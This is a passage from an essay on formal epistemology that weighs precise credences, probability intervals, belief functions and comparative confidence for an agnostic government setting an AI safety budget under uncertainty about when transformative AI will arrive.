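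Dividing the other possibilities more finely doesn't affect these reasons. If the government splits "not within ten years" into "later" and "never", a function that gave arrival 0.1 still does, and it divides the remaining 0.9 between the two new cases. The same goes for every other function, so the interval stays at 0.1 to 0.6, whereas equal shares took *p* from 1/2 to 1/3 and then to 1/4. But this depends on how the government found the ends of the interval. If it had arrived at 0.1 by listing ten futures and giving each an equal share, a longer list would change the lower end too. In the experiments on partition priming, people's stated ranges did shift with the list, so someone who reports an interval may still have this problem.

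If a government has no evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, only the probability interval from 0 to 1 completely avoids depending on whether it describes its ignorance in terms of arrival dates or speeds of progress. This is because the set of all probability functions over arrival dates matches the set of all probability functions over speeds of progress. A similar pair of quantities in climate science is the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls.

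An interval can also become informative without depending on how the possible outcomes are listed. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), the statistician Peter Walley considered a bag of marbles of unknown colours. Suppose 3 of the first 10 marbles drawn are red. Laplace's method adds one imaginary marble for each colour on the list, so the probability that the next marble is red is 4/12 if the list is "red" and "other", but 4/14 if it is "red", "blue", "green" and "other". Walley's approach can instead add two imaginary marbles and leave their colours open. The probability then ranges from 3/12, if neither is red, to 5/12, if both are. This interval of 0.25 to 0.42 is the same for any list of colours, and it narrows to between 0.29 and 0.31 after 30 reds in 100 draws.

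Bradley explains that no single probability function can both treat the colours alike and ignore how the list divides them, while sets of this kind do both and still learn. Someone has to choose the number of imaginary marbles, which controls how quickly the interval narrows. Bradley regards this choice as a matter of how cautious a learner the person wants to be. If we apply the method to seven decades of AI research without AGI and add two imaginary decades, the probability of AGI in the next decade is between 0 and 0.22. Most of the government's interval therefore rests on evidence other than the count of decades without AGI.

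With *p* anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the expected loss runs from 10 to 60 for Wait, 15 to 50 for Modest and 24 to 44 for Large. Options with overlapping ranges can sometimes still be ranked. A version of Modest that wasted one extra unit would lose between 16 and 51, almost the same range as the original, but it would be worse under every probability function. The three actual budgets can't be ranked this way, because each is best under some of the functions. A government with a credence of exactly 0.40 would be indifferent between Modest and Large, and would choose Large if its cost fell by one unit. With the interval, some functions would still favor Modest over Large after the same saving, and others would favor Large.

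## What goes wrong with probability intervals?

The government had evidence against values of *p* below 0.1 and above 0.6. Without any evidence, its interval would have to run from 0 to 1 and could never narrow, however much the government later learned about AI.

### Starting from 0 to 1

Philosophers call this problem belief inertia, and they usually explain it with a coin of unknown bias. Statisticians often describe opinions about such a coin with Beta distributions, each fixed by two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. These work like imaginary tosses, *a* heads and *b* tails, counted before any real ones. After 99 heads in 100 real tosses, the probability of another head is (*a* + 99)/(*a* + *b* + 100).

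| Imaginary heads (*a*) | Imaginary tails (*b*) | Probability of heads at the start | After 99 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| 395 | 1,975 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 9,899 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The first row is Laplace's rule of succession. The other rows also move towards heads, but they start with so many imaginary tosses that 100 real ones make little difference. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has no evidence against any choice of *a* and *b*, so her credal set has to contain them all. A large enough *a* brings the final probability as close to 1 as we like, and a large enough *b* brings it as close to 0. Her interval for the next toss is therefore still 0 to 1 after she has seen the coin land heads 99 times.

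Joyce, who gave the two-coin argument for intervals, accepts this. In his view, someone who knows nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how the tosses should change her mind. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is too widespread to accept. Someone with no evidence can rule out almost no probability functions, so her interval for any claim that could be true or false is 0 to 1.

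Someone who starts with intervals of 0 to 1 could narrow her interval for an event by learning its objective chance, but people rarely learn chances directly. She could infer from a coin's symmetrical shape that it is fair, but only if she already knew that factors such as the time of day don't affect how coins land. That knowledge comes from a physical theory, and her interval for the theory is also 0 to 1. She can't defer to an expert either, because her interval for whether that person is an expert is 0 to 1 too. Vallinder concludes that she will keep an interval of 0 to 1 for every claim that her evidence doesn't logically prove or disprove. She could say that four heads in a row are at least as likely as five, but not that the sun will probably rise tomorrow.

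Excluding opinions that start out extreme doesn't restore learning. Joyce mentions this repair without endorsing it, and Vallinder proves that it fails. Suppose we keep only the Beta distributions whose starting probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. The distribution in the third row of the table is still included, and it gives heads a probability of only 0.20 after the tosses. Distributions that respond less to evidence stay as close to 0.1 as we like, so the interval after the tosses runs from 0.1 to 0.99, which is wider than the interval before them. Limiting the ratio of *a* to *b*, as Vallinder suggests, can't restore learning either, because it only limits the starting probability, *a*/(*a* + *b*), which he had already shown isn't enough.

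Limiting the sum of *a* and *b* does prevent the inertia because, as Bradley points out, stubborn opinions cause it, whether or not they start out extreme. Walley's two imaginary marbles were a limit of this kind. If *a* + *b* can be at most 2, the interval can still start at 0 to 1, but after 99 heads in 100 tosses it is 0.97 to 0.99. With a limit of 100, the same tosses give 0.495 to 0.995.

However, the evidence doesn't determine the limit, and the other repairs have the same problem. A person could discard any function that gave a very low probability to what then happened, but her final opinion might depend on the order in which she learned things, and she could end up with no functions at all. She could also give each function a weight and shift the weights as evidence comes in. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, she would be more confident that the chance of heads is between 0.48 and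 0.52 than that it is above 0.6, even if her interval hadn't narrowed. Vallinder thinks any view that avoids inertia must go beyond the evidence. Defenders of intervals made the same objection to the principle of indifference, but they can still say that a precise credence goes much further beyond the evidence.

Bradley thinks inertia is the correct result for someone in complete ignorance. That person's credal set contains probability functions on which each head makes tails more likely on the next toss, and if she can't rule those functions out, she can't learn from the coin.

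A government with an interval of 0 to 1 for transformative AI would be in the same position. Suppose again that an AI system runs a factory for a year, which doubles the odds of arrival within ten years under every function. A function that gave arrival a probability of 1/3 now gives it 1/2, and one that gave it 1/5 now gives it 1/3. But for every value between 0 and 1, there is still some function that assigns it, so the interval hasn't changed. A total agnostic about AGI in 1956 would have learned nothing about when it would come from the next seventy years of research. To learn from evidence, agnostics have to rule out some functions before they see it.

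### White's coin

New evidence can also make an interval wider. The best-known example is Roger White's game with a marked coin. In one version, the person whose interval for AGI by the end of 2035 was 0.3 to 0.7 has a friend who knows whether AGI will arrive by then. The friend takes a fair coin and covers its markings, writing whichever of "AGI by 2035" and "No AGI by 2035" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The friend then tosses the coin, and it lands with "AGI by 2035" facing up.

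Before she looked, her probability for heads was exactly 1/2. Now she knows that the coin landed heads if AGI is coming by 2035 and tails if it isn't, so heads and AGI must have the same probability under every function, and her interval for heads becomes 0.3 to 0.7. She would have ended up with the same interval if the other face had landed up, because heads would then have had the same probability as no AGI, which also runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Philosophers call this widening dilation.

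White thinks this shows a problem with intervals. The person was ignorant about AGI, so seeing which statement landed face up shouldn't tell her whether a fair coin landed heads. She also knew before the toss that her interval for heads would be 0.3 to 0.7 whichever face she saw. According to van Fraassen's reflection principle, people should already hold the opinions they expect to hold once they know more. She should then have had an interval of 0.3 to 0.7 for heads before anyone tossed the fair coin, which is absurd.

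The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the face is irrelevant only to someone whose credence in AGI is exactly 1/2. If her credence is 0.7, there is a 0.35 chance that AGI is coming and the coin lands heads, and a 0.15 chance that AGI isn't coming and the coin lands tails. Those are the only two ways for "AGI by 2035" to land up, so the probability of heads given that face is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. With a credence of 0.3, the same face would lower the probability of heads to 0.3. People with different precise credences in AGI would all start at 1/2 for heads and disagree after seeing the face, though none of them would have reasoned badly, and an interval represents that disagreement within one person.

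The same distinction helps with the reflection principle. The function that assigns AGI a probability of 0.7 moves its probability of heads to 0.7 after one face and 0.3 after the other, which average to the 1/2 it started with. For every other function in the set, the two possible probabilities also average to 1/2. The two outcomes look identical only because the set's lowest and highest probabilities of heads are the same after either face. Her opinion before the toss wasn't fully precise either, since her probability that the coin would land heads with "AGI by 2035" facing up already ranged from 0.15 to 0.35.

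Anyone who finds the widening unacceptable has to say what she should believe instead. If she kept 1/2 for heads after seeing the face, she would have to adopt 1/2 for AGI too, and a coin toss is no reason to become so definite about AGI. So dilation seems to be the right response to a strange kind of evidence. But it means defenders of intervals can't treat a narrow interval as a sign of plentiful evidence, since her interval widened when she learned something. Under some cautious decision rules, she would even refuse a free look at the coin.

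### Two bets on AGI

Elga's objection is about choices. He imagines someone who knows they are about to be offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses 10 if a certain event happens and wins 15 if it doesn't, and the second reverses the payoffs. In the table, the event is AGI by the end of 2035.

| | AGI by 2035 | No AGI by 2035 | Expected value if AGI has probability 0.3 | Expected value if AGI has probability 0.7 |
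|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet alone | −10 | 15 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Second bet alone | 15 | −10 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Elga considers two bets on the same claim, offered one after the other. The first loses 10 if the claim is true and wins 15 if it is false. The second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Anyone with a precise credence in the claim will take at least one bet, because the first is worth taking below 0.6 and the second above 0.4. For someone with an interval of 0.3 to 0.7, each bet is good at some probabilities in the interval and bad at others. If she may refuse any such bet, she may refuse both and miss the certain gain. Elga finds this plainly irrational and argues that no plausible rule for choosing with intervals forbids it, so he concludes that credences should be precise.

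Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, shows that one well-known rule does forbid refusing both bets. The maximin rule chooses the option whose lowest expected value, across all her probability functions, is highest. Let *l* be the lowest probability she gives to AGI. If *l* is above 0.4, the second bet has a positive expected value under every function, so she will take it if she has refused the first. If *l* is 0.4 or less, refusing the first bet is worth at most 0 under the function that gives AGI a probability of *l*, whatever she does next. Accepting it is worth at least 5 under every function, because she can then take the second bet as well, so she accepts the first bet.

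With an interval of 0.3 to 0.7, she accepts the first bet. Stopping there has an expected value that could be as low as −2.5, while adding the second bet guarantees 5, so she takes both. The proof assumes that she looks ahead, remembers her first choice and expects to follow the same rule later. If she judged each bet on its own, she would refuse both under maximin. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich also pointed out that some rules for intervals forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum.

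The objection still applies to more permissive rules. Chandler proves that someone may refuse both bets under a rule that allows any option that is best under at least one probability function, because refusing the first is best if AGI has a probability of 0.7 and refusing the second is best if it has a probability of 0.3. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think a rule can reasonably permit this, and note that the rule Chandler favours gives odd advice elsewhere. Chandler observes that the person decides about one bet at a time and never chooses between "both" and "neither", so she doesn't break the usual ban on choosing an option that is worse whatever happens. Elga admitted that he had no further argument and could only ask readers to imagine the case vividly.

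The permissive rules may be defensible, but a government that follows one can lose money unnecessarily. Suppose one safety programme pays off only if AGI arrives by 2035 and another only if it doesn't, with the payoffs in the table. Officials who review the programmes separately could reject both. Officials who review them together can see that funding both is better than funding neither under every probability function.

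### Why 0.6 and not 0.61?

People use intervals because they can't justify a single probability, but then they have to justify both endpoints of the interval. In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr (2019) uses Elga's example of the stranger with the toothpaste to ask why the evidence should require an interval of 0.2 to 0.8 rather than 0.2 to 0.80001. If the evidence is too unclear to single out one probability, it is hard to see how it could single out one interval.

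A defender of intervals could reply that both intervals are permissible. But then a defender of precise credences could say the same of several precise numbers, and the claim that unclear evidence demands an interval would have no support. The defender of intervals could instead require the interval 0 to 1 whenever the objective chance is unknown. But people hardly ever know objective chances, so nearly all their uncertain opinions would be 0 to 1, and belief inertia would keep them there.

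Carr takes most seriously the reply that the interval's ends are blurred, so probability functions near them get less weight than those in the middle. These weights also deal with Elga's bets, because a person can choose by the weighted average. But Carr thinks the weights need an interpretation, and the natural one is that they are the person's credences about which probabilities their evidence supports. The person would then have an ordinary precise credence in AGI, and doubts about whether it is the right one.

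Carr uses this to answer Joyce's example. If all biases of a coin are equally likely, the probability of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is 17/101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether anyone thinks that knowing nothing about the coin makes it a clear mistake to bet on the die rather than the coin. Carr says no, because a person can have that credence and still be unsure whether her evidence justifies it.

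But her view doesn't help anyone find the rational credence. She holds that when the evidence is unclear, people should suspend judgement about which credences are rational, so a theory that specified the right one would undermine itself. A government that can't decide between 0.35 and 0.45 would still have to act on one of them, and each would justify a different budget.

DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of an interval are partly arbitrary, but attributes this to vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, or where a probability stops being plausible, so any sharp boundary is a simplification. Choosing one number inside the interval is arbitrary in another way, because it favours one way of weighing the evidence over others for no reason. He thinks that having to make some arbitrary choices doesn't justify making more. His objection to averaging over an interval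 also applies to weighting the probability functions.

DiGiovanni's answer reduces the arbitrariness without removing it, because people still have to judge how much reason they need to exclude a value. The philosopher Jon Williamson thinks we should use a single precise probability, because if that is too definite, a set with exact boundaries may be too, and we might then need a set of sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that models only need enough detail for their purpose. For example, we can ignore the moon when calculating a cannonball's path, but not when predicting tides.

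An interval with rough ends is detailed enough for the safety-budget example. If either end moved by several points, each of the three budgets would still be best under some functions. By contrast, moving a precise credence of 0.38 by three points would change the recommendation.

### Can an interval be accurate?

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy with rules such as the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster whose credence is 0.35 expects a penalty of about 0.228 if she reports 0.35, and 0.25 if she reports 0.5. Statisticians call the rule strictly proper because every report other than her true credence has a higher expected penalty.

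According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues proved in 2012 that no scoring rule that gives each forecast a single number can be strictly proper for intervals. Under the Brier score, for example, a forecast of 1/2 gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives. Suppose we extend the score by giving the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 a fixed penalty too. If that penalty is below 0.25, someone whose credence is 1/2 does better by reporting the interval. If it is 0.25 or more, someone whose credence is the interval never does better by reporting it than by saying 1/2. So no fixed penalty rewards both people for being honest. If the interval's penalty depends on what happens, the same problem arises with some other credence in place of 1/2.

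This is a serious gap, because accuracy is one of the main things people want from their beliefs. Philosophers have proposed ways to fill it. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler, for instance, describe a property weaker than strict propriety that a scoring rule for intervals can have. A defender of intervals could also deny that one number can measure how good it is to suspend judgement. These responses don't yet give a government a standard way to tell which of its advisers give good ranges. If it pays them by Brier score, they will have to turn their ranges into single numbers first.

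### A betting contest

We can also compare the two kinds of belief by how well people would do if they acted on them. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis simulate a contest between players who bet on a coin of unknown bias. Each test had 1,000 games. In each game, the players saw four new tosses and could then bet on one more.

The odds depended on a number *d*, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A bet on heads won 1 − *d* or lost *d*, while a bet on tails won *d* or lost 1 − *d*. Players could also abstain and score zero. The researchers ran tests with the chance of heads set at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and gave all players the same tosses and odds.

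One player, nicknamed Stan, had a precise credence. Stan started by treating all biases as equally likely, as in Laplace's rule, and always chose the option with the highest expected profit. The other players started with sets of distributions, ranging from those favouring heads to those favouring tails. The researchers tried nine rules for choosing with these sets.

Stan made significantly higher average profits than the other players across the games and coins. Stan consistently beat all of them when the coin was strongly biased, and some matched Stan on the other coins, but none did better. Stan was also the best at avoiding an overall loss, which is surprising because people often defend intervals as the cautious choice.

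The first game shows how this could happen. Suppose the first four tosses all land heads and *d* is 0.6. Stan's credence in another head is 5/6, so a bet on heads has an expected profit of about 0.23. A player whose set allows up to ten imaginary tosses has an interval of roughly 0.29 to 1. She should bet on heads under some functions in her set and on tails under others, so she abstains if she follows a cautious rule. Players who abstained while Stan was winning had no earlier profits to cover their later losses.

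Radzvilas and colleagues call this the ambiguity dilemma, because a wider set of probabilities represents ignorance better but earns the player less money. They don't think it is a reason to abandon intervals, and they say the right balance depends on the situation. With enough evidence, both kinds of player generally behave alike, so the contest measures how quickly they learn.

The contest also suited Stan, because the five biases were balanced around one half and his starting opinion favoured neither side. A precise player with a stubborn belief in heads would have done badly on the coin that landed tails nine times out of ten. The result shows that a well-chosen precise opinion can beat a wide set, but it doesn't help someone who has no idea which precise opinion to choose.

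The players also saw thousands of coin tosses from a process that never changed. A government can get somewhat similar data on how often AI systems fail a given safety test, and keeping a wide interval for the failure rate after hundreds of trials would waste that data. But transformative AI will arrive at most once, and by then it will be too late to place another bet.

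## Could agnosticism be neither a number nor an interval?

Someone who calls herself agnostic about AGI may have neither a probability nor a range of probabilities in mind. If we ask her whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2035, she may decline to take a side. Philosophers call this suspending judgement and treat it as a third option alongside belief and disbelief.

### Suspending judgement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* defines suspending judgement as believing neither a claim nor its negation. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues that this definition is too easy to satisfy. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they weren't agnostic, because they couldn't grasp the question.

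Thinking about a question without forming a belief isn't enough for agnosticism either. Friedman imagines two readers who wonder whether her mother served on the jury in a 1970 bank robbery trial. One sees that she has no evidence and suspends judgement. The other starts thinking, but a plumber interrupts him and he forgets the question. Neither has a belief, but only the first is agnostic. Friedman concludes that suspending judgement requires an attitude that represents a person's indecision. She later described it as a questioning attitude. A rival account in *Friedman on suspended judgment* requires an intention to settle the question. On that account, someone who thinks the date of AGI is unknowable and has given up trying to work it out isn't suspending judgement.

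Friedman also denies that suspending judgement is the same as having a middling credence. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (del Rio 2022) sets out her argument. A person who has no evidence about any of ten unrelated claims may suspend judgement on each. She also has no evidence about whether all ten are true, or whether at least one is, so she may suspend judgement on those claims too. But if her credence in each of the ten is 1/2, her credence that all are true is about 0.1 percent, and her credence that at least one is true is about 99.9 percent. With more claims, these figures get as close to 0 and 100 percent as we like, so no middling range can cover everything she may be agnostic about.

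A probabilist can reply that she should doubt that all ten claims are true, just as she should doubt that ten coins will all land heads. This assumes that she has a credence well below 1 in each claim, which an agnostic may not accept.

If every credence between 0 and 1 counts as suspending judgement, only certainty counts as belief. As del Rio points out, the usual rule for updating credences never lowers a credence of 1. So someone who believed in 2019 that AGI was decades away could never rationally become agnostic, however fast AI improved.

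Van Fraassen proposed in 1989 that a probabilist is agnostic about a claim if her probability interval for it starts at 0. Alan Hájek disputed this in *Agnosticism meets bayesianism* (1998) because he thought agnosticism generally involves middling probabilities. Bradley Monton also called the proposal inadequate in the same issue of the journal *Analysis*.

Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, explains one problem with such intervals. Updating never raises a probability of 0, so the lower end can't move. If a person's interval for AGI by 2035 were 0 to 0.6, news of an AI-run factory would raise the upper end, but no number of such factories would raise the lower end. She also wouldn't pay a penny for a ticket worth $100 million if AGI arrives by then. Duncan, who was writing about belief in God, calls this dogmatism. He didn't believe in God, but thought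 a proof of a famous mathematical conjecture written in the sky might change his mind.

Friedman's view avoids this problem, but it doesn't help set the safety budget. She allows that people who suspend judgement may still lean towards one side. One agnostic might have a credence of 0.2 that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, and another 0.5. The first should choose Wait and the second Large, so knowing that both have suspended judgement doesn't tell us what either should spend.

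### Ranking without numbers

A person who can't assign a probability to AGI may still be able to say that one outcome is more likely than another. In *Principles of Indifference*, Eva treats such comparisons as basic and asks which ones a person without evidence should make.

She could be equally confident in every case on a list. The philosopher John Norton favours this answer, which avoids the usual contradictions because no numbers have to add up. But the steps White used imply that she would also be equally confident in "later" and "later or never", so she wouldn't pay a penny to swap a ticket that pays $1 million if AGI comes later for one that also pays if it never comes. Eva makes this point with the cube factory and thinks such indifference is plainly irrational.

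Eva proposes that an agnostic make no comparison of confidence between the cases on a list. The agnostic can still be more confident in "later or never" than in "later", because two claims can be comparable with each other even when neither is comparable with a third. Eva also proves that if the agnostic has no evidence about anything and accepts a few modest rules, logic alone fixes the ranking. The agnostic is then at least as confident in one claim as in another only if the second entails the first.

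To prove this, suppose Eva were at least as confident in a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2035 as in AGI by 2035. Under one of her rules, negating both claims reverses the comparison, so she would be at least as confident in "no AGI" as in "no cure". She must also be at least as confident in "no cure" as in "AGI but no cure", because the second entails the first. So she is at least as confident in "no AGI" as in "AGI but no cure". But she isn't supposed to compare these two, because both are cases on the list "no AGI; AGI and a cure; AGI but no cure".

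This agnostic believes very little about AGI. She thinks it is at least as likely to arrive by 2035 as by 2030, but she can't say that it probably won't arrive next Tuesday.

Eva thinks the agnostic can nevertheless learn from evidence, and that this gives his view an advantage over intervals. He borrows an example from the philosopher Susanna Rinard, who argues against intervals of 0 to 1 in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*. Either all the marbles in an urn are green or only a tenth of them are. The agnostic doesn't compare these two hypotheses. But she does think "all are green and I will draw a green one" is more likely than "a tenth are green and I will draw a green one". Because of this comparison, drawing a green marble makes her more confident that they are all green. If she instead had an interval of 0 to 1 for "all green", belief inertia would prevent this.

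Defenders of intervals could try to rescue their view by requiring every probability function in the set to respect the same comparison. Eva answers that the interval still wouldn't move, but this is a mistake. Let *h* be the probability that all the marbles are green. The comparison requires *h* to be greater than (1 − *h*)/10, which means that *h* is above 1/11. The interval therefore starts at roughly 0.09 to 1. After a green marble, the probability of "all green" is

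*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/10)

This is above 1/2 whenever *h* is above 1/11, so the interval rises to between 0.5 and 1. Someone with an interval who makes Eva's comparison learns as much as Eva's agnostic.

The comparison also implicitly restricts *p*. Suppose again that an AI system is twice as likely to run a factory if transformative AI is less than ten years away. Anyone who thinks "arrival and such a factory" more likely than "no arrival and such a factory" has ruled out every value of *p* up to 1/3. Before anyone has seen such a factory, that already excludes Wait as the best budget.

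Eva's approach may not avoid the other problems with intervals either. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that effects like dilation also arise in a much broader class of theories. Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, replies to Norton that no model represents complete ignorance better than imprecise probability, but concedes that imprecise probability has trouble with learning.

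A ranking can guide the choice of budget if it includes something with known odds. The government could compare the arrival of transformative AI within ten years with drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If arrival seems more likely than drawing red when 40 balls are red, the government should choose Large. If arrival seems less likely than drawing red when 26 balls are red, it should choose Wait. But if the government can say only that arrival is more likely than drawing red with 10 red balls and less likely with 60, its ranking again gives an interval, from 0.1 to 0.6.

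### Leaving some weight uncommitted

The statistician Arthur Dempster and the mathematician Glenn Shafer developed belief functions in the 1960s and 1970s. With a belief function, a person distributes a total weight of 1, as with probabilities, but she can put weight on a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. For Ellsberg's urn, she puts 1/3 on red and 2/3 on "black or yellow", with none on either black alone or yellow alone.

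An agnostic government might put 0.1 on arrival within ten years and 0.4 on no arrival, and leave the other 0.5 uncommitted. The support for arrival is the weight that definitely favours it, 0.1. Its plausibility is all the weight that doesn't count against it, 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The government's probability interval for arrival therefore runs from 0.1 to 0.6.

Belief functions differ from credal sets in how they combine evidence. Suppose two advisers with independent evidence both report these weights. Dempster's rule multiplies each weight in one report by each weight in the other.

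| | Second adviser: arrival (0.1) | Second adviser: no arrival (0.4) | Second adviser: uncommitted (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser: arrival (0.1) | arrival, 0.01 | conflict, 0.04 | arrival, 0.05 |
| First adviser: no arrival (0.4) | conflict, 0.04 | no arrival, 0.16 | no arrival, 0.20 |
| First adviser: uncommitted (0.5) | arrival, 0.05 | no arrival, 0.20 | uncommitted, 0.25 |

The rule then discards the 0.08 in conflict and scales up the rest to add up to 1. This leaves 0.12 on arrival, 0.61 on no arrival and 0.27 uncommitted, so the range for arrival narrows to between 0.12 and 0.39. Large is no longer best anywhere in that range. If the government had pooled two credal sets that both ran from 0.1 to 0.6, the range would have stayed the same. But the narrower range is justified only if the evidence is independent. If both advisers relied on the same study of AI progress, the rule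 counts that study twice.

A person with no evidence leaves the whole weight of 1 uncommitted. Arrival then has a support of 0 and a plausibility of 1, the same bounds as the interval that could never narrow. She can still learn, though, because combining this state with the first adviser's report gives her exactly the adviser's weights. The rule takes those weights as given, so somebody still has to explain why the evidence supports arrival to degree 0.1.

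The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that the rule can go badly wrong when reports conflict. To adapt his example, suppose one adviser puts 0.99 on AGI within ten years, another puts 0.99 on AGI never arriving, and each puts the remaining 0.01 on "later". The rule gives "later" all the weight because it is the only outcome neither adviser has ruled out, even though both thought it very unlikely. Leaving a little weight uncommitted prevents this. If each adviser puts 0.98 on the outcome they think most likely, puts 0.01 on "later" and leaves 0.01 uncommitted, the combined weights are 0.49 for AGI within ten years, 0.49 for never and only 0.015 for "later".

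To choose a budget, the government can treat support and plausibility as an interval, or it can turn the weights into one probability. Philippe Smets proposed dividing uncommitted weight equally among the possibilities it covers, but then the choice again depends on how the government partitions those possibilities. With two cases, "arrival" and "no arrival", arrival gets 0.1 plus half of 0.5, or 0.35, which favours Modest. If the government splits "no arrival" into three cases, arrival gets 0.1 plus a quarter of 0.5, or 0.225, which favours Wait.

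### A likelihood and a grade of confidence

Climate scientists often report a probability separately from the strength of the evidence for it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has not always done so. Its guidance for the 2001 report tied confidence levels to probabilities, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* by Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues. "Very low confidence" meant a probability of 0 to 5 percent, and "medium confidence" meant 33 to 67 percent.

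An agnostic couldn't use that scale to report having no idea whether AGI will arrive by 2035. "Very low confidence" in its arrival would mean that it almost certainly won't arrive, and "medium confidence" would make her report identical to that of someone with strong evidence for even odds.

The guidance also recommended judging certainty by how much evidence there was and how far experts agreed. Since 2010, the IPCC has used these two criteria to grade confidence from very low to very high. It has a separate scale for likelihood, on which "likely" means at least 66 percent. An agnostic about AGI could report a probability of 10 to 60 percent with low confidence. But the IPCC usually gives likelihoods only for findings in which it has high confidence, and a low confidence grade alone would not give the government a probability to multiply by its losses.

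Like second-order probabilities, the grade makes no difference to a one-off choice under the standard calculation. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, wants confidence to affect the choice itself. Hill adds it to credal sets, so a person can be more confident that *p* lies in a wide range than in a narrower one inside it.

### When the list is incomplete

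All these methods start from possibilities that somebody has thought of. If nobody has imagined a consequence of AI, policymakers can't rank it, assign it any weight or suspend judgement about it, just as Friedman's cavemen couldn't suspend judgement about the Higgs boson.

They could add "something else" to the list, but it is hard to assign a probability to this catch-all, as Grossi found with unknown ways to survive. New evidence makes the problem worse. Suppose an analyst gives 45 percent to each of two models of AI progress and 10 percent to "some other model". An AI system then runs a factory for a year, and the chance of this was 20 percent under one model and 10 percent under the other. To update, the analyst also needs the chance under "some other model". But that phrase doesn't describe how AI progresses, so nothing rules out any figure from 0 to 100 percent. The updated probability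 of the catch-all could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 43 percent.

Once somebody describes the missing model, the analyst can add it to the list. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø suggest keeping the ratios between the old probabilities. If the analyst gives the new model 20 percent, the two known models and the catch-all fall from 45, 45 and 10 percent to 36, 36 and 8 percent. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new model should get.

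Conflict between reports can also suggest that the truth might not be on the list of possibilities. Smets allowed people to interpret the conflicting weight this way and keep it instead of discarding it. In the version of Zadeh's example where the advisers leave nothing uncommitted, 99.99 percent of the weight is in conflict. But "within ten years", "later" and "never" cover every possibility, so the conflict can't come from a missing one, and at least one adviser must be badly wrong.

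The two columns of the safety-budget table also cover every possibility, because transformative AI either arrives within ten years or doesn't. Unawareness therefore doesn't stop the government from giving arrival a probability, but it does make the loss figures doubtful. The figure of 100 units for Wait covers only harms that somebody has described. The government could add an allowance for unknown harms, but it would also have to estimate how much of that harm each programme would prevent, and nobody can test a programme against unknown harms.

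## How do you choose when you hold an interval?

If the probability of arrival within ten years is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, each budget has a range of expected losses: 10 to 60 for Wait, 15 to 50 for Modest and 24 to 44 for Large. Each budget has the lowest expected loss for some probabilities in the interval, so the government needs a further rule to choose between them. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) works through a numerical example in which these rules lead to different choices. They also lead to different choices of safety budget.

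Below, *L*(*p*) is a budget's expected loss when the probability of arrival is *p*. The Modest budget, for example, has *L*(*p*) = 8 + 70*p*.

### The least favourable probability

If the government follows the maximin rule, as the bettor did who took both of Elga's bets, it chooses the budget with the smallest value of

highest *L*(*p*) for *p* from 0.1 to 0.6

The expected loss rises with *p* under all three budgets, so the least favourable value is always 0.6. At that value, the expected losses are 60 for Wait, 50 for Modest and 44 for Large, so the government should choose Large.

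The statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of statistics on worst cases, and Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) later gave this rule its standard justification in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as though applying maximin to some credal set. The most distinctive condition is that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, a player facing Ellsberg's urn might think a bet on black and a bet on yellow equally good. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which one to take, her chance of winning is exactly 1/3, however many of the 60 balls are black. The coin toss gives her known odds in place of unknown ones, and Gilboa and Schmeidler assume she won't think that worse.

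Under this rule, the safety budget depends only on the upper end of the interval. If the upper end were 0.35, the highest expected losses would be 35 for Wait, 32.5 for Modest and 34 for Large, so the government should choose Modest. If it were 0.2, they would be 20, 22 and 28, and the government should wait. A government that had ruled out every value below 0.59 would choose the same budget as one that had ruled out nothing below 0.6. Small errors in the upper end don't change the choice here, since any value above 0.40 leads to Large. But evidence that AI might be slow to arrive has no effect unless it excludes the highest values.

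The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that people should also consider the best case. His rule gives a weight *w* to the worst case and the remainder to the best, and chooses the budget with the smallest value of

*w* × highest *L*(*p*) + (1 − *w*) × lowest *L*(*p*)

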